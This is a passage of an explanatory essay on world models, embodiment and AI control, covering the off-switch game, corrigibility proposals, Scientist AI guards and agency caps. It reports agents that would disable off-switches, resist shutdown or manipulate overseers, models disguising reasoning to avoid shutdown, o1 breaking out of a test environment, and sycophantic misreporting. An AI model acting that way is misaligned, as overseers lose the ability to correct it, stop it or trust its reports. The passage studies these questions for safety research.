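*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a related result for agents that can pursue long sequences of goals. Suppose a robot's push opens a sticky door with probability p. The robot can either raise its left arm and then aim for the door to open at most k times in 100 pushes, or raise its right arm and then aim for it to open more than k times. A robot that chooses well raises its right arm when k is small and its left arm when k is large, switching when k is close to 100p. Anyone who watches which arm it raises as k varies can therefore estimate p.

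In general, suppose an agent can handle any goal with up to n steps and succeeds at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent. Then its choices reveal every probability P in its environment with an error of at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

If P is 0.5 and the agent is perfect, goals of 51 steps are enough to bring the error down to 0.1. An agent that succeeds only half as often as the best one needs goals of 101 steps. So even an unreliable agent must contain an accurate model of its world if it can pursue long enough goals.

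Richens and colleagues present this as an answer to Brooks, who thought the world was its own best model. Brooks's robot Herbert isn't a counterexample, because it had only one task and the theorem is about agents with many possible goals. An agent that cares only about the immediate result of its next action doesn't need a model either.

The original proof assumed that the agent sees everything relevant and never acts at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions. However, an agent's choices give a less accurate picture of its world when it acts at random.

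Both theorems concern what an agent must know, not how it learned it. In experiments by Richens and colleagues, agents learned from recordings of random actions in an artificial world with 20 states and 5 actions. The researchers could extract a fairly accurate model of that world from the agents, even though the agents failed completely at some goals. An agent can therefore learn the model that the theorem requires from recordings that include actions, at least in a world this small.

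### What movement and the senses add

An experiment with kittens seemed to show that animals have to move to learn to see. Richard Held and Alan Hein (1963) raised kittens in the dark, apart from a few hours a day inside a drum with striped walls. One kitten walked around the drum, and its harness pulled a second kitten along in a small basket. Both kittens saw much the same scenes, but only the first one's steps changed what it saw. Afterwards, the kittens that had walked stretched out their paws when lowered towards a surface and avoided an apparent drop, while the kittens that had ridden in the basket did neither.

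Later critics pointed out that these tests measured whether a kitten could use its eyes to guide its movements. The passengers may have seen the drop without knowing what to do about it. They had also spent weeks learning that moving their legs didn't change what they saw, which was true only in the basket. Walk, Shepherd and Miller (1988) reported that kittens that couldn't move about still learned to avoid a drop if they had something interesting to watch. Held and Hein's passengers caught up within days once they could walk around in the light, so an animal that has learned passively may need only a little practice.

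People born blind show how much language can make up for a missing sense. In a 2021 study by Judy Kim, Marina Bedny and colleagues, blind and sighted adults made similar judgements about whether two things of the same kind would be the same colour, and gave similar explanations. The blind participants agreed less about the colours of particular things. This fits the difference between facts and inferences in the case of filtered training data. A blind person who knows what cars are for can work out that they come in many colours, but has to be told that strawberries are red. However, blind people have bodies and other senses, so their case is a poor test of what a mind could learn from text alone.

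Language models provide a closer test. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared four models with people on about 4,442 words. Both rated, for example, how exciting a flower is, how much we experience it by smell, and how much we experience it through movements of the torso. The test was whether each model's ratings were as close to an individual person's as another person's were.

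| Kind of feature | Comparisons in which the model was as close as another person |
|---|---|
| Non-sensory, such as emotion | 16 of 28 |
| Sensory | 4 of 24 |
| Movement | 2 of 20 |

All six successes on senses and movement came from GPT-4, which had learned from images as well as text. Gemini had also learned from images but had no successes. In a separate analysis, Xu and colleagues found that models with visual training were closer to people on features related to vision, as the grounding argument would predict.

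A model's ratings could differ from people's because it knows less or because it uses the scale differently. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* describes evidence that training models on some of the human ratings can considerably improve their other ratings, which suggests that some of the gap comes from how models answer. These models are also several generations old. Even a model that misjudges how much people use their torsos when interacting with flowers might give excellent advice about growing them.

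Models trained on video and robot recordings follow a pattern like that of Held and Hein's passengers. In 2025, researchers at Meta trained a model, V-JEPA 2, to predict what happens in more than a million hours of video. They then trained it on less than 62 hours of robot arm recordings that included data on the arms' movements. This was enough for the model to plan how to pick up and place objects in laboratories it had never seen.

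Developers often call such systems *world models*. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) points out that people use this name for several things, from video generators to learned simulators. The differences matter here because a video generator trained on the two lights could reproduce their flashing perfectly, but a robot couldn't use it to predict what would happen if the robot forced X on.

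### Physics without a laboratory

An agent without a body can do well at physics, which suggests that reasoning about the physical world doesn't require one. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished problems from working theoretical physicists. A world expert could solve a typical one in about a day or less. GPT-6 Astra got 49 of the 50 right, at an average cost of under $3 per problem. One problem is to predict the size of the patterns that develop just above a flat plate when air or water flows over it. An experimenter might measure them in a wind tunnel, but the expected solution is to simulate the flow and measure the patterns in the simulation.

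Chandra and colleagues also tested the agents without internet access. Astra then solved 46 of the 50 problems, only three fewer than with access. The researchers conclude that leading models have effectively memorised large parts of the physics literature.

These results refute the strong claim that a system without a body can't reason well about the physical world. They are less informative about how anyone discovers the physics in the first place. The equations of fluid flow summarise many experiments by people with bodies and laboratories, and Astra could use the equations because those people wrote them down.

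The problems also called for known techniques. Chandra and colleagues write that agents working alone have solved important open problems in mathematics but haven't yet made a notable breakthrough in theoretical physics. They point out that physicists also have to construct theories, ask the right questions and turn those questions into calculations. A lack of contact with the world doesn't obviously explain the difference, since human theorists also work mostly from measurements that other people have made.

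### Predicting first and acting later

*The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) argues that acting still matters, because of the order in which today's agents learn. Brains evolved to control bodies, and they predict because prediction improves control. Developers of language-model agents instead train a model to predict text first, then connect it to software that carries out its commands, stores its memories and decides when to stop. The paper calls the boundary between the model and this software a "Cartesian cut", after Descartes' division between mind and body.

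The paper accepts that this works well, for much the same reason that Lampinen and colleagues give. Text and code record what people did and how they corrected their mistakes, so a model doesn't have to rediscover it all. But an agent that learned this way may have a poor sense of what it can do with its tools, how likely it is to fail and how to recover. For example, a self-driving car trained on recordings of good drivers would have few examples of steering back from the edge of the road, so a small error that took it there might lead to a bigger one.

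The model also learns about its situation only through a limited amount of text. A person carrying a tray feels it start to tip and corrects it without putting the feeling into words. A language-model agent learns that something is wrong only if the surrounding software reports it, and small changes in the format of those reports can change how the agent behaves.

Developers could remove this weakness by training a single system to perceive, remember and act, with constant feedback from the results. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* describes such systems as "integrated agents" that should cope better with surprises, although they currently need a lot of data and engineering. But people also use the text channel to log an agent's commands, check its permissions and stop it. An integrated agent would make more of its decisions internally, where people can't easily inspect them. It would plausibly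 be more capable but harder to control, though nobody has measured how large either effect would be. The paper leaves open whether training on human records can produce robust general agents or whether they have to learn by interacting with the world.

### Do code, tools and simulations count as acting?

To learn from an intervention, an agent has to set something itself and see what follows, but it doesn't need a body. Suppose a website is slow whenever its log files are long. The long logs might be slowing it down, or heavy traffic might be causing both. A coding agent can turn off the logging and measure the speed, which is the same experiment as forcing on one of the lights. Today's coding agents routinely run such experiments, so they can learn about causes in software as directly as a robot can learn about causes in a kitchen.

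An agent that experiments in a simulation learns what follows from the programmer's assumptions. If the programmer assumed a shared coin, forcing X on in the simulation will switch Y on half the time, even if the real box contains a wire. Simulations of flow over a flat plate are reliable because people have tested the equations thoroughly. Nobody knows enough about how a new drug acts in the human body to write a simulation that could replace a trial.

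Even a chatbot can experiment through its users, for example by telling someone to restart a router and asking what happened. But the results can mislead the chatbot if people follow its advice only in certain circumstances. If users restart the router only when the fault already seems minor, restarting will look more effective than it is, just as the drug did in the hospital's records.

Developers who want to keep an agent isolated could let it design experiments and have people decide which ones to carry out. This would turn an infinite alignment tax into a finite one for any question that an experiment can answer. If somebody forced X on once a day and reported the result, the agent would usually know within ten days whether there was a wire. For a question that needs a million trials, the delay could make the agent useless. People also couldn't relay the corrections that a robot needs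 many times a second while it learns to balance. To learn balance, the agent would need a body, a good simulation or recordings from another robot that had already learned.

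## Would shared goals, or no goals, remove the tension?

Developers isolate an agent because they don't trust what it would do with more freedom. They would have less reason to restrict an agent that had exactly the same goals as they did, or a system that understood the world but had no goals.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) models a robot that shares its overseer's goal. The robot wants whatever is best for the overseer but isn't sure what that is. When it considers an action, it can act without consulting the overseer, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the overseer to allow it or switch the robot off.

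Suppose the action is worth +10 to the overseer with probability 0.6 and −10 otherwise. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the overseer knows the action's value, waiting yields 10 when the action is good and 0 when it is bad, for an average of 6. The robot therefore does better by 4 on average if it waits than if it acts at once, its next best option.

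In general, if U is the action's value to a rational overseer, the incentive to wait is

Δ = min{ E[U | U > 0] · P(U > 0), E[−U | U < 0] · P(U < 0) }

The first term is what the robot gains by waiting instead of switching itself off, and the second is what it gains by waiting instead of acting. In the example they are 6 and 4. Neither term can be negative, so the robot never has a reason to disable the switch. A Q-learning agent tolerates interruptions because its learning rule ignores them, but this robot benefits from the switch because the overseer's decision gives it information. Control also helps the robot and overseer do better together, since the robot could earn only 2 by itself.

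### When the agent knows more than its overseer

The robot's incentive to wait shrinks as it learns. If it thinks the action is good with probability p, where p is at least 0.5, it gains 10(1 − p) by waiting. That is 4 when p is 0.6, 0.1 when p is 0.99, and nothing when the robot is certain.

At that point the robot is indifferent, so any chance of human error gives it a reason to bypass the switch. If the overseer makes the wrong choice with probability e, the robot gains 10(1 − p − e) by waiting. It therefore waits only if the overseer is less likely than the robot to be wrong. If the overseer errs 5% of the time, a robot that is 90% sure will wait, and one that is 96% sure will act.

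People would sometimes want a robot to disobey an order. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't let the toddler switch it off. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) proves that the best possible robot obeys every order only if the person giving the orders is perfectly rational. In the paper's simulations, the robot disobeyed more often as it learned what the person wanted, until it followed only the orders that were best for that person. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes a debate over whether ignoring a mistaken shutdown order is desirable or a flaw.

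Developers could keep the robot deferential by making it less sure of itself than the evidence justifies, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this makes the robot less valuable to its overseer. The loss was steeper when the robot had more actions to choose from, so the most capable agents may lose the most value under this method.

The agent may also bypass an overseer who never makes mistakes. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a person wants to delete some files. Only the person knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the AI knows which version the deletion code is written for. All four combinations are equally likely.

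| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always waits, the person should refuse on version 1.0, where running the code is worth −1 on average, and agree on version 2.0, where it is worth 2, for an overall average of 1. But if the AI runs old code without asking and waits only when the code is new, the average is (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 1.75. So the AI does best by sometimes bypassing the person, even though they have the same goal.

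If the AI could tell the person which kind of code it has, the person could make every decision correctly and the average would rise to 2. Control therefore lowers the average by 0.75 only when the AI can't communicate this. But Garber and colleagues proved that a limited amount of communication can make the AI defer less often, and so can giving the person more information. They also proved that an AI that knows everything the person knows need never defer. An advanced agent may know nearly that much, and its reasons may be too long or too technical to explain.

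An agent can also learn before deciding whether to defer. In the original game, the overseer is the only source of information about the action's value. Suppose instead that the robot could disable its switch, study the overseer's behaviour until it knew that value, and then decide. Its payoff would be 6, minus any loss from studying. Waiting for an overseer who errs 10% of the time is worth 5, so the robot would disable the switch if that loss were less than 1.

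An agent that expects to learn everything it can about people's values, and then no longer need their corrections, may start resisting those corrections now. Safety researchers call this the problem of *fully updated deference*. One reply is that an agent that really had learned people's values would do at least as well as people could by correcting it, so they would lose control but get what they wanted. This reply holds only if the agent's method of learning values is right.

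### When the agent has the goal wrong

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how a single programming error can affect such an agent. The agent can choose a safe plan worth 1, or a risky plan that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. In 10% of cases, its programmers have made a sign error, so it values the −50 outcome at +54.

The faulty agent is still uncertain, but only between 2 and 54. Both are better than shutting down, so it has no reason to obey an order to stop. It causes the disaster in 5% of cases, which lowers the average payoff by 2.5, and no other gain in the game is large enough to offset that. The off-switch theorem doesn't apply here, because it assumes that people's true values are among the possibilities the agent considers.

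Carey then considers an agent hard-coded to obey a shutdown order. People can tell it to take the safe plan and switch it off if it disobeys, which earns 0.9 on average. But the faulty agent will avoid the place where the switch works if it can. A large reward for shutting down makes even the correct version shut down and do no work. A reward equal to what the agent would otherwise have earned works only if avoiding the switch would reduce the agent's total reward. If the agent could gain even slightly by using the switch's parts for something else, it would dismantle the switch.

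Carey concludes that developers need a small shutdown module that they can verify separately and that works even when the rest of the system is wrong. *Human Control* (2023) reaches a similar view of value-learning agents. Its guarantee that these agents will obey requires, among other things, that the agent can work out the person's values from what it observes and that the person doesn't order unnecessary shutdowns.

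Even an agent with a correct and benevolent goal might try to manipulate its overseers. Clark (*The Veto Variable*, 2026) points out that the people who can override an agent are usually a tiny fraction of the people whose welfare it cares about. If ten people hold the override and the agent gives equal weight to the welfare of eight billion, the ten people's welfare makes up about a billionth of the total, so the agent could decide that manipulating them is worth the harm to them. Clark's argument assumes that the agent is settled on its goal and doesn't expect oversight to correct its mistakes. An agent that valued those corrections would lose something by manipulating the people who make them.

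### Deference as an aim

An agent that defers to people only because it calculates that they know better will stop deferring when that calculation changes. Some developers therefore want agents to accept correction for its own sake. *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's guidance for its models, by Askell and Carlsmith, tells Claude not to undermine appropriate human oversight during the current period of AI development, "even if Claude is confident in its reasoning". It gives this priority over broader ethical principles because training is imperfect and a model may have bad values without knowing it. Claude is supposed to let authorised people stop it, but it doesn't have to do whatever they say.

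Potham and Harms (2025) go further in *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* and propose making deference the agent's only aim. Their agent would try to keep a particular person or group, its *principal*, able to understand, correct and stop it. It would have no other goals, because any of them could give it a reason to resist. If asked to maximise a company's profits, it would first ask about the timescale and acceptable methods.

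An agent whose only aim is deference has a reason to stay intelligent. In one of their examples, an agent notices that it is using more resources than it needs. It could cut its use to 45% of the current level, but that would make it "sluggish and stupid", and so less helpful to its principal. It cuts to 80% instead and asks whether that is the right balance.

In another example, the principal asks for a pamphlet denying the Holocaust, and the agent refuses and offers accurate history instead. Potham and Harms count this as a failure, because the agent is pursuing a goal other than keeping its principal in control. To guard against such requests, they want certification for principals and technical limits on some commands, but those limits would also restrict the principal. Their paper is a research plan, and little testing has followed.

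Developers could also rank deference above an agent's other aims without removing them. Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* gives an agent five separate values in strict order, with deference first and the task last, so no amount of success at the task can outweigh a loss of deference. Nayebi proves that such an agent accepts correction in the partially observable game. In the file example, an agent that always deferred and couldn't communicate would earn 1 instead of 1.75.

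*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) offers a method that, under certain conditions, doesn't reduce performance. The paper starts from a gridworld like Leike and colleagues', in which a detour lets the agent disable its off switch. Suppose the direct route is worth 40 if the agent can refuse to shut down and 20 if it has to accept shutdown, while the detour is worth 36. If developers simply forbid refusals, the agent takes the detour, which is the nearest unblocked strategy.

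Hudson instead lets the agent freely refuse to shut down, so it doesn't need the button. The developers then reward each route as if the agent were going to refuse, and add a small bonus if it accepts. With a bonus of 1, going straight and accepting is worth 41, taking the detour and accepting is worth 37, and going straight and refusing is worth 40. The agent therefore goes straight to its target and shuts down if asked. It gains nothing by staying switched on, because it receives the reward as soon as it chooses and has no goals for what happens afterward.

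Hudson proved that this works for nearly any goal, as long as the goal doesn't value its own survival and the same action has the same results whichever goal the agent has. Until somebody requests a change, the new agent does as well as the original. So control over shutdown and changes of goal, at least, doesn't have to make an agent less capable.

The proof assumes that the agent can work out the value of each action correctly, but real agents can only estimate it. Hudson's experiments used gridworlds and prompts. In one, a prompt based on the method greatly reduced how often language models disguised their written reasoning to avoid being caught and shut down. The method also shares a weakness with the patches that Carey examined. If dismantling the button itself benefited the new agent, the agent would still do it, so developers have to make sure that interfering with the shutdown channel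 always carries some penalty.

Accepting correction may even make an agent more capable. Hudson says that an agent learns its developers' intended goal more effectively if it doesn't resist training. But developers need to train it to accept decisions without also training it to agree with them. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that a model which has learned to treat a human challenge as a sign of error may give way even when the human is wrong. The overseer then learns nothing by asking "are you sure?" In the file example, the AI would have new code but say it was old because the person seemed to expect that. To be useful, a deferential agent has to tell its overseer when the overseer is mistaken and still let the overseer decide.

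### A system that understands but has no goals

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes avoiding the conflict by building AI that isn't an agent. It separates what a system understands from its goals and its *affordances* (the actions open to it). Developers can make a system safer by narrowing its knowledge, reducing what it can do or limiting how far ahead it plans. The proposed system, Scientist AI, would keep its knowledge but have no goals.

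It would have two parts. One would generate theories that could explain the data, and the other would use those theories to answer questions with probabilities. Suppose it had only watched the box with two lights, and assigned equal probabilities to the shared coin and the wire. Asked whether Y would come on if somebody forced X on, it would answer 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1 = 75%. It could also work out that forcing X on would be a good experiment, because the two theories predict different results, but people would decide whether to run it.

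A prediction can change the outcome. If people learn that a candidate has a 90% chance of winning, some may not bother to vote. Bengio and colleagues suggest asking the system what would happen in an imagined world where it doesn't exist or has no influence, so that it can't make its forecasts come true by publishing them.

Scientist AI is also meant to guard ordinary agents. Before an agent acted, the guard would estimate the probability of harm and block the action if it exceeded a limit set by people. Suppose the limit is 0.1%, and the guard gives a 2% probability to a theory of the software in which a command erases customers' data. The guard blocks the command, although it is probably harmless. A guard that understood the software better might rule that theory out and let the agent continue, so a more intelligent guard could reduce the alignment tax.

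Bengio and colleagues expect more computing power to make Scientist AI both safer and more accurate, because its training has a single best solution and the extra power should bring it closer to that solution. If they are right, intelligence and control would improve together. But a system without goals can still become part of an agent. If a program uses it to estimate the probability that each of 1,000 actions will make money, then carries out the one most likely to, the program and the predictor together pursue a goal.

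A tool that makes plans raises a similar problem. *Tools want to become agents* observes that the best plan for using somebody's resources may be to use the AI itself as an agent, since the AI is one of those resources. An honest planning tool might recommend this even if it had no goals of its own.

Scientist AI began as a research plan, and in June 2025 Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, to develop it. Companies have started using ordinary language models as guards, as Anthropic does in auto mode. These guards do part of the job Bengio and colleagues intend for Scientist AI, but they lack the safeguards against dishonesty and hidden goals that are the point of the design.

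### Why tools might lose to agents

The writer Gwern Branwen argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that systems limited to answering questions will be less intelligent and less profitable than agents. The economic argument is that people would rather have a car that drives them to their destination than a good set of directions. Human help can also stop being useful. In chess matches between teams that combined people and computers, people at first improved on the computer's play, but by around 2007 teams increasingly lost because of their human members' mistakes.

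Branwen argues that learning and reasoning involve choices, and that a system that chooses well will learn faster. Suppose a machine fails above some unknown temperature between 0 and 1,024 degrees. Starting at 512 and always testing the middle of the remaining range narrows the answer to a one-degree range in ten tests. Ten evenly spaced tests chosen in advance narrow it only to a range of about 93 degrees. A system can similarly choose which examples to study, which parts of a question to concentrate on and how long to think.

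Branwen adds that an agent can always behave like a tool by only answering questions, so the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool. This is the subset argument again, with the same limitation. The agent has to learn when acting helps, as he acknowledges, and a developer with a fixed budget might get a better tool by not training it to act.

Many of the choices on Branwen's list also happen inside the computer. A language model that gives more attention to one word than another makes a choice in his sense, but nobody loses control of anything. A system could choose its own training examples without being able to send an email, and Scientist AI could propose the next temperature to test. These examples show that a system should be free to direct its own thinking, but it may not need lasting goals or the freedom to act on the world.

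Branwen would reply that no sharp boundary separates an algorithm from its surroundings, and that an algorithm can do more as it controls more of the layers between itself and those surroundings. How much more has to be measured by experiment. Losing internet access made little difference to GPT-6 Astra's performance in Chandra and colleagues' physics tests, but the physicists had chosen well-defined problems. It would make much more difference to an agent that has to fix a company's software.

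Developers may also end up with agents when they only wanted effective tools. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, argues that training a system to be more effective tends to make it more driven. It cites OpenAI's o1, which broke out of its test environment to fix a broken test. But companies also make agents on purpose because customers want them, so the trend toward agents doesn't show that tools would become agents even if developers tried to prevent it.

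### Capping agency without capping intelligence

In *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, Boddy and Joseph (2025) propose measuring a system's agency separately from its intelligence. They divide agency into three parts: how rigidly a system keeps its preferences, how far it proceeds without asking people, and how persistently it pursues a goal after setbacks. Existing tests of AI agents mostly measure how many tasks the agents complete, which mixes agency with ability.

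Their method looks for a direction in a model's internal activity that corresponds to each part. Let h be the activity at some layer and v the direction for persistence. The developers replace h with

h + αv

and adjust α until a separate probe, which reads persistence from the model's activity, gives the value they want. An agent that ran critical infrastructure might be persistent but ask for approval often, while a research assistant could work more independently. Regulators could set limits for each industry, insurers could charge more for high-agency systems, and governments could ban systems above some ceiling.

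Boddy and Joseph haven't tested this yet. Persistence is likely to be the hardest part to separate from ability, since an agent that keeps trying after an error will probably also keep trying after a ban. Researchers could vary α and measure accuracy on single questions, success on long tasks and attempts to get around restrictions. If the attempts fell much faster than the successes, a cap on agency would help control the agent with little loss of ability. If they fell together, the cap would mostly limit what the agent could do.

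### Accepting less than full control

Minai (2025), in *Bounded Alignment*, argues that people should stop expecting complete control of generally intelligent agents, because it is impossible even in principle. He contrasts safety attributes, such as obedience and honesty, with performance attributes, such as autonomy, creativity and lifelong learning. He argues that even a robot waiter needs all the performance attributes because it will meet situations nobody planned for, and that the same abilities would let it deceive and disobey. In his view, the best available result is an agent whose behaviour is almost always acceptable to almost everyone it affects, which people already accept from well-behaved humans and trained animals.

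This conclusion depends partly on Minai's definition of general intelligence as the ability of an autonomous agent to exploit its environment on its own behalf. A system like Scientist AI wouldn't qualify, however many scientific problems it could solve. A robot waiter also probably doesn't need the drive for self-preservation that Minai considers basic to any general intelligence. It could handle a spilled drink and an angry customer well even if it didn't mind being switched off.

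The comparison with people and animals also leaves out scale. If 99.99% of an agent's actions are acceptable and its copies take a million actions a day, 100 a day are unacceptable. A badly trained dog can bite only the people near it, but thousands of copies of an agent can make the same mistake at once.

Milli and colleagues want robots to eventually decide intelligently when to obey, since a robot with an accurate model of what people want can do better than one that follows every order. For now, they want developers to err towards obedience, even if that loses some of this benefit, because the model will probably be wrong. They found that a robot obeys less than it should if it doesn't know about something people care about, and obeys more if it also considers irrelevant things. A richer understanding of what might matter to people can therefore make a robot easier to control.

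Obedience and performance also overlap more than Minai's two lists suggest. Milli and colleagues remark that a coffee-making robot is unlikely to sell well if it ignores your order. Understanding an order takes intelligence, because people leave out most of what they mean, and an agent that misunderstands will waste its other abilities on the wrong task. When Ouyang and colleagues trained versions of GPT-3 to follow instructions in 2022, people preferred the answers of a trained model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original model with 175 billion.
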